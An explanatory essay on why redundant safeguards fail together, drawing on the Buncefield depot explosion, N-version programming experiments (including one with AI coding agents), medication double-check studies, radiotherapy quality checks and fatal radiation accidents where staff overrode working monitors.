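Tank 912 at Buncefield, a fuel depot in Hertfordshire, had a gauge and a separate high-level switch that worked on different principles, and both failed on the same night. The official account, the COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, appeared in 2011, after the criminal trials had ended. (COMAH stands for Control of Major Accident Hazards, and the Authority consists of Britain's safety and environmental regulators working together.)

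Petrol began flowing into the tank at 6:50 p.m. on December 10, 2005. At 3:05 the next morning the gauge stuck, so the control-room screen showed a constant level while the tank went on filling. The system had three alarms for rising levels, and the supervisors relied on them to know when to act. All three took their reading from the stuck gauge, so none sounded.

The high-level switch should then have closed the inlet valves and sounded its own alarm, but it did neither. At 5:37 a.m. petrol started to spill from vents in the roof. It formed a cloud of vapour about 360 metres across, which exploded shortly after 6 a.m., probably because of a spark from the firefighting water pump. The explosion injured more than 40 people and the fire burned for five days. Nobody died, partly because it was early on a Sunday and the industrial estate next door was quiet.

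To test the switch, a technician raised a lever to imitate the tank's floating lid reaching the switch, then returned it to horizontal, its working position. The lever could also go down, because the manufacturer sold the same switch as a low-level alarm, which technicians tested by lowering the lever. On a high-level switch, a lowered lever disabled the switch. A padlock was supposed to hold the lever horizontal, but Motherwell Control Systems, the contractor that installed the switch, apparently thought the padlock was only there to prevent tampering, and left it off.

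So after a test, technicians could leave the lever down, or it could drop on its own. The switch could pass its test and be useless a moment later, which is the h in the formula above. According to IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, maintenance tests indicated that the switch worked, but operating staff said it didn't. After the explosion, the manufacturer added a pin that stops the lever from going below horizontal.

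The depot was also slow to fix faults it knew about. By early April 2004, staff knew that the previous switch on Tank 912 was broken, but they kept using the tank and didn't get a new switch until July. A neighbouring tank had no working switch for at least nine months. If every repair in the earlier example took nine months, the miss probability would rise by 0.04 × 0.75 = 0.03, which is more than the 0.02 from undiscovered faults.

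The gauge and the switch were connected by how people looked after them. An analyst looking only for shared mechanical faults would have found very little connection, because a jammed gauge can't move a lever on a switch. But Motherwell had installed the switch and also maintained the gauge, and the depot had no effective system for tracking faults in either. The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August. Supervisors often freed it by raising it to the top and letting it settle again, and nobody found out why it kept sticking. The depot's defect log contained none of the 14 incidents, and its operations manager didn't know how often the gauge stuck.

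The Competent Authority points out that the gauge was unreliable and the switch was disabled, so each fault made the depot more dependent on the other device. Managers never considered the two together. The gauge stuck 14 times in about 100 days, or about 50 times a year. At that rate, even a properly maintained switch that failed one time in 50 when needed would have let through roughly one overflow a year if nobody had noticed the stuck gauge before the tank was full. The supervisors must have noticed it nearly every time, which may have made the problem look less urgent than it was.

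One supervisor had asked for a back-up high-level switch because the gauge was getting worse. An identical switch, installed and tested by the same people, might well have been missing its padlock too. Later versions of the gauging system offered a cheaper improvement, an alarm that could sound when the level on the screen didn't match the filling data. This alarm uses the same gauge but can still detect when the gauge has stuck, because the level in a tank that is being filled shouldn't stay constant.

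### Twenty-seven programs that should have failed separately

Two copies of a computer program contain the same bugs, so a second copy offers no protection against them. *N-version programming* is meant to avoid this problem. Several programmers separately write programs to the same specification, and the computer takes the majority answer. The usual calculation of its reliability assumes that the programs fail independently.

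In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Knight and Leveson told them not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a common set could have removed the same shared faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million inputs and compared each program's 241 outputs for each input with those of a heavily tested reference program.

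Six of the programs never failed, and 23 gave the right answers more than 99.9 percent of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 of the inputs. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would imply about 127 such inputs, a figure that The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) also gives. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. The common faults all involved programs from both universities, so shared teaching at one university can't explain them.

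Several of the shared faults were errors in geometry. A program can test whether three points lie on a straight line by checking the angle at one of them. The angle is zero if that point is at an end of the line and 180 degrees if it is between the other two, and more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case.

Voting still helped a great deal. An average program failed about 700 times in the million tests, while an average group of three, taking the majority answer, failed about 40 times. That made the group some 17 times more reliable. If the failures had been independent, as the usual calculation assumes, the group would have failed about once, an improvement of several hundred times.

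Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three of his former students objected that the experiment had tested only a casual classroom version of the method. They said the problem was too small, the testing inadequate and the rules for the programmers too loose. In their view, a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults, and their own experiments had given different results.

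Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered their critics that their programs had failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates, and that the UCLA programmers were students too. They also said the critics had measured the wrong thing. The latest UCLA study counted identical faults, but a majority vote goes wrong when programs fail on the same input, even if their faults differ. Some programs in the 1986 experiment had failed together because of faults in seemingly unrelated parts of the code.

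The best answer to the critics came from a NASA-led study of 20 programs written by a method close to UCLA's. One of the critics, John Kelly, took part in the study, which also found that the failures were not independent. Eckhardt and colleagues explain in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* that hardware is a poor guide here because parts can wear out independently, while software fails through mistakes in its design. The critics were right that one small problem can't settle the question for all software, but Knight and Leveson had said so in their original paper.

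Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the 1986 specification to AI coding agents. The agents made 69 attempts, using 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 acceptance tests. These programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many programs failed on exactly the same inputs even though different models had written them in different languages. Most of the failures came from two conditions that depend on the smallest circle containing three points. Many agents instead calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger.

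A majority vote among three of these programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Most of that gain came from outvoting one very bad program, whose 10,469 failures account for more than half of the 387 average. The other 47 programs averaged about 173. Ron and colleagues nevertheless present the reduction as strong evidence for the method.

### Why hard cases defeat separate programs

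The year before Knight and Leveson's paper, D. E. Eckhardt and L. D. Lee published a mathematical explanation of why separately written programs fail together. It assumes only that some inputs are harder than others, so it applies even when the programmers haven't copied from each other or had the same teachers.

Let d be the difficulty of an input, meaning the share of all the programs that people might write for the task that would fail on it. Two programmers who work separately both fail on that input with probability d × d. The average over all inputs is

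P(both fail) = average of d² = (average of d)² + variance of d

If two separately written programs failed independently, the probability that both fail on an input would be the square of the average difficulty. The actual probability is that square plus the variance in difficulty across inputs. Variance can't be negative, so the programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, unless every input is equally hard.

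Suppose that nobody gets 98 percent of the inputs wrong, but half of all programs fail on the remaining 2 percent. The average program then fails on 1 percent of inputs, so independence predicts that two programs will fail together on 1 input in 10,000. The true figure is

0.02 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.005, or 50 in 10,000

On any single input, the two programs fail independently. But when one fails, the input must be hard, and on hard inputs the other program has a 50% chance of failing too.

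The same reasoning applies to a self-check and a monitor. The pipeline radiographer's survey meter and alarm were working and shared no parts, but the job was a hard case for both because he couldn't read the meter in the dusk or hear the alarm over a tractor.

Knight and Leveson suggested that compilers and tests catch one programmer's odd mistakes well but often miss misunderstandings that many people share. If so, testing makes each program more reliable but leaves the faults most likely to make programs fail together.

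### Safeguards with different weaknesses

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that both programs come from the same pool, so that the same inputs are hard for both. In 1989, Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller worked out what happens when people deliberately use two different methods. If an input has difficulty a for one method and b for the other,

P(both fail) = (average of a) × (average of b) + covariance of a and b

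The covariance is positive when the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods. Unlike a variance, it can also be negative. If the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other, the two fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

For an invented example, take a lookout who has to spot people walking into a dangerous area. One in ten of them arrives at night. The lookout misses 5.5 percent of people at night and 0.5 percent by day, or 1 percent overall. The site can add one of three monitors, each of which misses 2 percent overall:

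| Monitor | Misses at night | Misses by day | Lookout and monitor both miss, per 10,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second lookout | 11% | 1% | 6.5 |
| Switch on the gate | 2% | 2% | 2 |
| Thermal camera | 0.2% | 2.2% | 1.1 |

Although the monitors have the same overall miss rate, the camera is the best choice. A warm body stands out most clearly when the ground is cold, which is also when the lookout sees worst. Even with twice the miss rate, the camera would keep the site about as safe as the gate switch would.

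Staggering proof tests is another way to do better than independence. A monitor is most likely to have failed just before its test, because hidden faults have had the longest time to build up. If technicians test two identical monitors on the same day, both are most likely to have failed at the same time. With annual tests and one hidden fault per monitor every 25 years, the chance that both have failed averages 5.3 in 10,000, compared with the 4 in 10,000 found by multiplying their separate miss rates. Testing them six months apart lowers the average to 3.3 in 10,000, with the same devices and the same number of tests. These figures leave out shared causes, but separate visits help with some of those too, because a mistake on one visit can't disable both monitors.

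Methods with opposite weaknesses are harder to find for a task like programming. Ron and colleagues concluded that changing the AI model, the agent software or the programming language did not amount to a different method in Littlewood and Miller's sense.

### How much data it takes

A self-check and a monitor tend to fail together if the monitor misses a larger share of the demands that the self-check missed than of all demands. This is easy to check with programs, because a computer can run a million inputs and a reference program identifies the wrong answers. Ron and colleagues also calculated a correlation for each pair of programs, which is 1 if both fail on exactly the same inputs and close to 0 if their failures hardly overlap.

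Accident analysts seldom have such counts, so they judge dependence from what the two tasks have in common. In 2021, the NRC published a model in which analysts identify how a failure at one task changes the circumstances of the next and which kinds of mental error this makes more likely. They therefore have to explain why they expect dependence, which they don't have to do when they only choose one of five levels.

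A claim that two safeguards fail together no more than once in 10,000 demands needs a great deal of evidence. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no joint failures in n demands is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95 percent confidence, n has to be large enough that a rate of one in 10,000 would produce such a clean record no more than 5 percent of the time:

(1 − 0.0001)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ 29,956

The claim therefore needs about 30,000 demands without a joint failure, or about 47,000 with one. Tank 912's gauge stuck about 50 times a year, which is a very high rate of demands for a real installation. Even at that rate, collecting 30,000 demands would take 600 years.

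Testing the two safeguards separately takes far fewer tests than testing them as a pair, but the saving depends entirely on assuming that they fail independently. About 300 demands without a miss are enough to support a miss rate of one in 100 for the self-check, and about 150 support one in 50 for the monitor. Multiplying the two rates gives 2 joint failures in 10,000 after only 450 tests, whereas testing the pair directly would take about 15,000. The 450 tests provide no evidence about whether the failures are independent.

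Butler and Finelli reach a similar conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They argue that statistical testing can't establish the very low failure rates needed for software whose failure could kill people, and that experiments can't justify assuming that separately written programs fail independently. According to Knight and Leveson's reply, US regulators accept no more than about one failure in a billion hours for an airliner's critical systems. Showing this by testing alone would take about 3 billion hours without a failure, or more than 340,000 years on one machine.

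A company can estimate the conditional miss probability with far fewer demands if it stages them, by making the self-check fail and seeing whether the monitor responds. About 150 staged demands without a miss would support a rate of one in 50, provided they resemble real ones. Realistic demands are difficult to stage because an exercise at a quiet training site leaves out the hurry, darkness or noise that makes people miss a survey on a real job, and those conditions may also make the alarm fail.

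## Does a second person catch what the first one missed?

A second person catches some of the first one's mistakes, but usually far fewer than multiplying the two people's miss rates would predict. Most of the evidence comes from hospitals, where nurses and physicists have checked their colleagues' work for decades. The result depends heavily on whether the second person works out the answer independently or only confirms the first person's answer.

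### One dose, checked two ways

A doctor orders 5 milligrams of a drug per kilogram of body weight for a child who weighs 18 kilograms. The drug comes as a liquid with 50 milligrams in each millilitre, so the correct volume is

5 × 18 ÷ 50 = 1.8 millilitres

The nurse who prepares the dose weighs the child on a scale set to pounds, reads the 40 as kilograms, and calculates 5 × 40 ÷ 50 = 4 millilitres, more than twice the correct amount.

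In a *primed* check, the nurse shows a colleague the syringe and says it holds 200 milligrams, which is 4 millilitres. The colleague divides 200 by 50, gets 4 and signs. The colleague's arithmetic is right, but it starts from the nurse's incorrect figure of 200 milligrams.

In an *independent* check, the colleague goes back to the order and the scale without hearing the first answer, and gets 1.8 millilitres. The two nurses then compare results and see that one is wrong.

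Even an independent check fails if both nurses start from the same wrong number. If the first nurse has written "40 kg" in the chart and the second uses that weight, the second will also calculate 4 millilitres. Weighing the child again would catch the mistake, and an infusion pump programmed with a maximum dose might too.

### What nurses do on the wards

In 2016, trained observers followed 298 nurses at a children's hospital in Sydney as they gave 5,140 doses. The hospital required an independent check for 3,563 of these and had written instructions for doing one. Nurses did an independent check for 36 of the 3,563, a primed check for 3,296, and an incomplete check or none for 231. *Outdated, overused and ineffective* (Westbrook, 2026), by the researcher who led the study, cites it as evidence against making double checks compulsory.

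A reviewer looked for errors by comparing the observers' notes with the patients' charts, without knowing which doses had been double-checked. There were 72 errors per 100 double-checked doses and 71 per 100 other doses. The rates are high because the study counted any departure from the doctor's order, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, except late or early doses. After adjustment for differences between patients, nurses and wards, the odds of an error were 11 percent lower with a double check, but the data fit anything from 35 percent lower to 21 percent higher. A modest benefit from primed checks is still possible. The study provides almost no evidence about independent checks, because nurses did so few.

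For another 1,577 doses, the hospital let nurses decide whether to get a second check, and they asked for one on 416. There were 29 errors per 100 double-checked doses and 37 per 100 of the others, a statistically significant difference. Nurses with less than two years' experience were more likely to ask, perhaps because they were unsure. The checks may not have caused the whole difference, because a nurse who asks for one may also be taking more care over that dose. If they did, each error avoided took about 80 minutes of the second nurse's time, at an average of 6.4 minutes per check.

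Earlier studies don't settle the question. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, a systematic review from 2020, found only 13 studies that met its criteria, most of them of poor or middling quality. The largest was a 1992 trial on wards for elderly patients. *Oncology nurses‘ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* reports that double checking reduced errors in that trial from 2.98 to 2.12 per 1,000 doses, or one error prevented for about every 1,160 checks. But the trial relied on charts and voluntary incident reports, and the Sydney observers found errors at more than 200 times the trial's rate. The drugs and definitions differed, but the gap is so large that staff in the 1992 trial probably never noticed or reported most of their errors.

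A children's intensive care unit in the United States removed its compulsory double check for high-risk drugs and followed 4,417 patients over 40 months. Westbrook notes that errors, deaths and length of stay did not increase. The results for deaths and length of stay are reassuring, but these measures are insensitive because few medication errors kill patients or prolong their stay. The error count came from staff reports, and removing the second nurse also removes someone who might have noticed and reported an error.

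### A trial of truly independent checks

Westbrook's team published a randomized trial in March 2026 that had nurses carry out the independent double checks the Sydney policy had asked for. Eighty-two nurses from two children's hospitals worked in pairs through two-hour simulations in which some doses contained planted errors. Each pair used single checks for some sets of medicines and independent double checks for others, in random order. The last column of the table shows what two nurses would catch if each missed as many errors as a nurse working alone and their misses were unrelated.

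| Nurses | Errors caught alone | Errors caught with an independent double check | Prediction if misses were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 66.3% | 77.7% | 88.6% |
| Under 5 years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% | 92.7% |
| More experienced | 63.2% | 82.5% | 86.5% |

The second check helped overall, but it left 22.3 percent of the errors undetected, about twice the predicted 11.4 percent. A nurse alone missed 33.7 percent. If the first nurse in a pair missed the same share, the second nurse's conditional miss probability was

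0.223 ÷ 0.337 = 0.66

The THERP equation for high dependence gives 0.67 for a checker with this miss rate. One match doesn't validate the equation, but "high" describes the dependence between these nurses' checks better than "zero" does, even though the trial required them to check separately.

Some of the shortfall came from the first nurse. Westbrook writes that nurses were 10 percent less likely to detect planted errors when working in pairs than when checking alone. This apparently compares nurses acting as the first of two checkers with nurses working alone, since the pairs' combined result was better than a single nurse's. The effect was larger for nurses with under five years' experience, who caught 26 percent more errors alone than as first checker. The second nurse therefore had to make up for a weaker first check before the pair could do better than one nurse alone.

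Oddly, the less experienced nurses did better alone than their senior colleagues, and the trial's abstract doesn't explain why. The simulations also contained far more serious mistakes than an ordinary shift would, which probably kept everyone more alert. The trial had no primed checks, so it can't show how much worse those would have been. Independent checks added about five minutes to each set of medicines in the trial, and nurses told the researchers that such checks were not feasible on a busy ward.

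### Why the second look gets weaker

*Social loafing* is psychologists' term for reduced effort in a group. It is most likely when nobody can tell who contributed what, when a partner is known to be good, or when two people do exactly the same work.

Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, tested this question with a task modelled on breast-cancer screening. Participants searched 320 blurred images for a letter E, which appeared in only a tenth of them. Some worked alone. Others believed they were the first or second inspector in a team, but their computers were not connected, and Cymek combined their results afterwards.

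In the first experiment, inspectors could not see their partner's answers. Those working alone found 40 percent of the targets, and teams found 71 percent. Two solo inspectors whose misses were unrelated would have found about 64 percent (1 − 0.6²). Teams found more because their members individually did slightly better than solo inspectors, finding about 50 percent in first position and 46 percent in second. If misses were unrelated at those rates, teams would have found 73 percent, just above their actual score. Knowing that somebody else was checking did no measurable harm in this experiment.

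In the second experiment, the second inspectors saw marks that they thought their partner had made. A script had placed the marks, correctly identifying every target in the first 240 images and none of the nine in the last 80. Second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for first inspectors. But when the marks stopped, they still found 3.05 of the nine targets on average, and solo inspectors found 3.21. Because the supposed partner had missed all nine, this staged demand directly measures the conditional miss probability, which was 66 percent. Solo inspectors missed 64 percent. With about 20 people in each group, the experiment could easily have failed to detect a moderate effect.

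Other experiments have found a clearer loss. In one that Cymek describes, people who proofread a document after a highly reliable reader spent less time and missed more errors, but those who followed a less reliable reader did not. In a simulated chemical plant, where participants had other work to do at the same time, second inspectors cut their checking substantially when they could see a reliable partner's ratings, but not when they couldn't. In another plant simulation, two people monitoring the same automated system at the same time each checked so much less that together they covered no more than one person working alone.

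These experiments suggest that hiding the first person's answer from the second matters most when the first is usually right and the second is busy, as is normal on a hospital ward. In a mammography study that Cymek cites, second readers who could not see the first diagnosis detected slightly more cancers but also raised slightly more false alarms.

The evidence on seniority is thinner. Nurses say in interviews that junior staff defer to senior colleagues, but the experiments described here did not vary rank. *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018) comes closest. It tested nurses in a simulated emergency with a planted wrong dose and a planted wrong drug. Of the pairs told to double-check, 33 percent caught the wrong dose and all caught the wrong drug, compared with 9 and 54 percent of those on single checks. The two groups handled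 different drugs, and the double-checking nurses may have been more careful because they were giving insulin. In some of the double-checking pairs, the first nurse voiced a concern and the second wrongly dismissed it or hurried the first nurse along. A second person can therefore talk the first out of a correct suspicion, and multiplying their two miss rates does not account for that risk.

Time pressure probably weakens the check as well. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* describes 29 errors that were still correctable when the nurses double-checked, all of which reached the simulated patient. In 14 cases the nurses checked the incorrect step and approved it. The study had no unhurried comparison group, so it doesn't show how much of the failure was due to haste.

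Checkers also skip steps in simulations, where nobody's life is at stake. *Opioid Room of Horrors*, which used a simulation with planted hazards, found that staff completed a median of one of the seven items in the double check. Only 48 percent of participants checked the dose, the most frequently checked item. A signature on a chart doesn't show these omissions. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a 2026 review, warns that a documented check may not have been independent, and lists interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a second nurse among the main obstacles.

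### Which radiotherapy checks would have caught the error?

A radiotherapy clinic may check one treatment a dozen times. Before the first session, a physicist and a doctor each review the computer plan that sets the dose and beam direction. Therapists then take X-ray images called port films to confirm the patient's position and, before switching on the beam, pause to compare the machine's settings with the plan.

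Eric Ford and colleagues at Johns Hopkins and Washington University in St. Louis tried to find out which of these checks were worthwhile. They reviewed reports of errors that staff had caught before anyone was harmed and judged which checks could have detected each error. *Quality Control Quantification (QCQ)*, their full 2012 account, covers 4,407 incidents, 292 of them potentially serious. The physicist's plan review could have detected 63 percent of the potentially serious incidents, while none of the other 14 checks reached 50 percent.

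Single checks did poorly largely because errors enter at different stages and each check examines only part of the treatment. A physicist reviewing the plan on Monday can't see that the patient is in the wrong position on Tuesday. Combining seven checks raised the figure to 97 percent, and further checks added nothing. The combination included both plan reviews, port films, the therapists' pause and a measurement of the radiation passing through the patient. It worked because the checks covered different kinds of error, like the lookout and the thermal camera.

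Before many complex treatments, staff run the machine with nobody on the table to see whether it delivers the planned beams. Ford, Terezakis and colleagues (2011), in *A Quantification of the Effectiveness of Standard QA Measures at Preventing Errors*, put this check's error detection rate close to zero. If the plan targets the wrong spot, the machine passes the test by irradiating that spot as planned. Ford pointed out that the test takes up a lot of staff time, according to Medical Xpress' *Combination of existing safety checks could greatly reduce radiotherapy errors* (2011).

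All these percentages describe what a check *could* have caught if the person doing it had noticed the problem. Gopan, Zeng and colleagues (2016), in *The effectiveness of pretreatment physics plan review for detecting errors*, measured how many such errors reviewers actually caught at one institution. Physicists caught 47 (38 percent) of the 125 potentially severe errors that had gone through their plan review and that the review could have detected.

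If physicists at Ford's two clinics had been equally fallible, their plan review would have caught about 24 percent of the serious errors instead of 63. The 97 percent for the combination would shrink as well, though by less, because the average serious incident was detectable by four different checks. If each of the four catches 38 percent of what it could and their misses are unrelated, all four miss with probability

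0.62⁴ ≈ 0.15

So roughly one in seven of these "detectable" errors would still reach the patient, and more if the checkers tended to miss the same ones.

Like the radiography accident files, these incident reports probably leave out some successes, such as mistakes that a physicist fixes on the spot, and some failures, such as errors that nobody notices.

Gopan, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *Utilizing simulated errors in radiotherapy plans to quantify the effectiveness*, avoided both problems by planting 17 errors in six mock patient charts and asking eight physicists to review them. The physicists caught 67 percent overall, though they may have looked harder than usual because the charts were artificial. They caught 92 percent of the cases in which the planned dose differed from the prescription, but none of them noticed a plan based on the wrong CT scan. Adding a second physicist would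 do little to catch an error like that, which all of them find hard to spot.

### Reviewing the plan or measuring the dose

A detector on the far side of the patient can measure the radiation that comes through during treatment. It responds to some errors that a person reading the treatment plan can't see, such as a patient in the wrong position. Estimates of its value vary widely. In a 2011 abstract on work partly funded by the equipment maker Elekta, Ford and colleagues reported that it could have detected 83 percent of 250 near misses. In a larger analysis from the same two hospitals a year later, the figure was below 50 percent. The published abstracts don't explain the drop, but it shows how much such ratings depend on which incidents the reviewers include and what they assume the detector would reveal.

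*A quantification of the effectiveness of EPID dosimetry and software‐based plan verification* (Bojechko, Phillps and colleagues, 2015) examined 343 later incidents. For treatments with external X-ray beams, it estimated that measuring the dose before treatment could have detected 6 percent of incidents, and measuring it during the first session 74 percent. The 74 percent is an estimate of what the detector could catch, so it isn't directly comparable with the 38 percent that physicists actually caught.

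The two methods also act at different times. A plan review can stop an error before the patient receives any radiation, whereas the detector works only while the beam is on. If the treatment is spread over 30 equal sessions, an error found after the first has affected a thirtieth of the dose. If the whole dose is given in one session, a reading that staff check afterwards comes too late to protect the patient, so the detector has to be able to stop the beam.

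A dose measurement also cannot reveal that the doctor prescribed the wrong dose, since the machine will deliver what the plan says. Bojechko and colleagues therefore combined dose measurement with software that checks prescriptions and records against fixed rules and flags combinations that are unusual compared with past treatments. Together the methods could have detected 91 percent of the X-ray incidents.

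### When to keep the second person

Defenders of double checks mostly want fewer and better ones. ECRI's *Independent Double Checks* argues that double checks are worth the effort for certain high-alert drugs if staff do them properly. The results for experienced nurses in the 2026 trial support this, as do those for the optional checks in Sydney, which nurses had a reason to request.

*Medical error in neonatal units*, a 2026 survey of 89 Italian units, is weak evidence against limiting double checks to the riskiest drugs. Units that double-checked only high-alert drugs had six times the odds of reporting frequent errors compared with units that double-checked everything, but units with no second check did not differ significantly from those that checked everything. Partial checking is unlikely to be worse than none, so the pattern probably reflects other differences between the units or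 in how readily they report errors.

The main argument against routine double checks is the nursing time they take. *SAM-I Work Package 3 Research Protocol* (Fylan, Lawton and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate from the Sydney study that second checks took about 133 nursing hours a day in a 340-bed hospital. Patients may wait longer for pain relief or antibiotics while one nurse looks for another, and the second nurse has to interrupt other work. If the checks are primed, the hospital spends those hours without getting an independent monitor.

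Machines can do some of this checking better than people. People match labels to wristbands hundreds of times a day, so they do it without full attention, while a barcode scanner works as well at the end of a shift as at the start. An interlock, such as a pump that cannot deliver a dose above a set limit, keeps working when the ward is busy. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses*, a 2025 review, found two studies of electronic medication systems, and both reported a small but significant fall in errors.

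A person is still the better choice when the check requires judgement, such as whether this drug makes sense for this patient, or when somebody can redo a calculation from the original data. These checks should be rare enough to get proper attention, and the second person should not hear the first answer. Radiography's two-person rule likewise provides an independent check when the assistant reads a survey meter, but a primed one when the assistant is told that the source is back.

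Some double checks also serve a purpose that error studies don't measure. Hospitals require two signatures for opioids partly to prevent theft, and the second nurse can help with that without recalculating the dose.

Fylan and colleagues plan to remove routine double checks from six services at three NHS trusts in England, so nurses there will normally check alone. New and temporary staff will be encouraged to use a "supported single check", in which they prepare the medicine themselves and ask a colleague about one specific point, such as a difficult calculation. This keeps the kind of check that looked useful in Sydney, one that the nurse had a reason to ask for. But the check is still primed if the colleague hears the proposed answer along with the question.

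## Why do people ignore, disable or lean on a monitor?

People may dismiss a monitor's alarm even when the danger is real and the alarm sounds in time. In two fatal accidents in the early 1990s, a radiation monitor correctly indicated an exposed source, but trained staff decided that the monitor was wrong.

### Soreq, 1990

An irradiation plant at Soreq, Israel, sterilized medical supplies and spices with 340,000 curies of cobalt-60, thousands of times as much as a radiography source contains. A hoist lifted the rack of cobalt out of a deep pool, and conveyors carried cartons past the rack. The IAEA's *The Radiological Accident in Soreq* describes how the cartons jammed shortly after 5 p.m. on June 21, 1990. The controls automatically began to lower the rack, but a carton stopped it less than a metre down.

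A switch on the hoist was out of adjustment, so a light on the control console showed the source as "down", safely in the pool. A radiation monitor inside the entrance maze detected very high radiation and set off a horn. A senior colleague who didn't know the equipment switched off the power to stop the noise. He met the operator outside, told him about the contradictory signals and suggested calling the radiation safety officer. The operator, who seems to have been in a hurry, turned the power back on at about 5:35 without calling anyone, and the light and the horn both came back on.

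He later explained that the rack and its "down" signal had never failed, whereas the monitor had given a false alarm about three years earlier. But the light's perfect record was weak evidence that it would reveal a stuck rack, because the rack had always come down when the controls lowered it. The monitor's record was also good, with one false alarm in three years.

The disagreement between the monitor and the light was no reason to doubt the monitor either. The monitor received power only when the hoist switch indicated that the source was down, so a genuine alarm could sound only while the light showed "down". A third signal, the jam warning, also indicated danger. Damaged boxes had trapped source racks at similar plants since 1975, and in 1981 the supplier had recommended a steel shroud to prevent this, but the Soreq plant had not yet fitted one.

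To get in, the operator had to defeat the door lock, which opened only after the monitor had passed a test by responding to natural background radiation. The monitor's detector tubes had lost sensitivity with age, so it sometimes failed this test when nothing else was wrong. To save time, operators had learned to switch a key on and off while holding down the test button, which created electrical pulses that the circuit counted as background radiation. The operator opened the door by unplugging the monitor, which silenced the horn, and then using this trick; both steps were necessary.

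He carried a portable meter but didn't check it against the small test source in the door frame. The meter did not work on the range he had selected, and there was a spare in the next room. Cartons hid the rack from view. After about a minute, his eyes burned and his head pounded, and he ran out. He had received 10 to 20 grays (1,000 to 2,000 rads) and died 36 days later.

### Indiana, Pennsylvania, 1992

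At the Indiana Regional Cancer Center in Pennsylvania, a machine treated tumours by pushing a wire with an iridium-192 source near its tip through catheters in the patient's body. On November 16, 1992, the end of the wire broke off inside an 82-year-old woman. The machine pulled back the rest of the wire and showed the source as safely stored, while a monitor on the wall flashed red.

The technologists saw both signals and went in. One of them unplugged the monitor and plugged it back in, and it stopped flashing. The physician in charge, who had 30 years' experience in radiation oncology, also relied on the machine, and nobody used the hand-held meter. NRC's *Oncology Services Corp., Harrisburg, PA; Order Imposing Civil Monetary Penalties* (1995) concludes from interviews that he knew the monitor had been flashing. The company that ran the centre denied this and said the monitor was not flashing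 while he was in the room.

The woman returned to her nursing home with the source still inside her and died five days later. According to NRC's *Loss of an Iridium-192 Source and Therapy Misadministration* (1993), the official autopsy gave acute radiation exposure as the cause of death, and the source exposed more than 90 other people. The company disputed that radiation had killed her. The source was discovered because it set off an alarm at a waste facility in Warren, Ohio, 11 days after the treatment.

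Glenn (1993), in *New Information Potentially Relevant to Licensing Board Proceeding*, passed on the company's explanation of why the staff trusted the machine. Green "safe" lights were on at the door, the console and the machine. The manufacturer, Omnitron, had told the company that the wire couldn't break and had trained staff to rely on the console. The machine also had an alarm for any change in the wire's length, but it did not work during an emergency retraction, and nobody had told the staff. An earlier wall monitor had reportedly given false alarms, though the centre had replaced it about a year before.

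The red light was the only signal based on measuring radiation in the room. The three green lights all belonged to the machine that had failed, but they made it look as if most of the evidence pointed to "safe".

The centre's licence required staff to stay out if they believed the alarm, and to carry a portable meter or an audible dosimeter when they went in if they thought the monitor was broken. Staff could follow this rule without deciding which signal was correct.

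Three weeks later the same kind of wire broke at the company's centre in Pittsburgh. This time staff detected the loose source at the end of the treatment and recovered it, according to NRC's *Bulletin 92-03* (1992). The company had by then warned its other centres about the first accident, which probably helped, because people who have just learned that a wire can break are more likely to believe an alarm that implies it has.

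### How often is an alarm real?

The chance that an alarm is real depends on how common the danger is as well as on the quality of the monitor. Suppose a source is exposed on 1 in 10,000 approaches. The monitor detects 95 percent of exposed sources and gives a false alarm on 0.5 percent of safe approaches. In a million approaches there will be 100 exposed sources and 999,900 safe approaches, so

real alarms = 100 × 0.95 = 95

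false alarms = 999,900 × 0.005 ≈ 5,000

share of alarms that are real = 95 ÷ 5,095 ≈ 1.9 percent

Fewer than 2 alarms in 100 are real, even though the monitor classifies more than 99 percent of approaches correctly. The next table shows the effect different improvements would have.

| Change | Real alarms | False alarms | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 5,000 | 1.9% |
| Monitor detects every exposed source | 100 | 5,000 | 2.0% |
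| One-tenth as many false alarms | 95 | 500 | 16% |
| One-hundredth as many false alarms | 95 | 50 | 66% |
| A second meter confirms each alarm | 90 | 50 | 64% |

Better detection hardly changes the share, because nearly all the alarms come from safe approaches. A second meter helps about as much as removing 99 percent of the false alarms. The last row assumes that the second meter also detects 95 percent of exposed sources, wrongly reads high in 1 percent of safe cases, and errs independently of the first.

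A clear reading on the second meter also lowers the chance of an exposed source, from about 1 in 54 to about 1 in 1,000. But the worker has to take this reading from a safe distance and treat the first alarm as real until then. If workers stopped only when both instruments detected a source, they would miss 10 of the 100 sources instead of 5.

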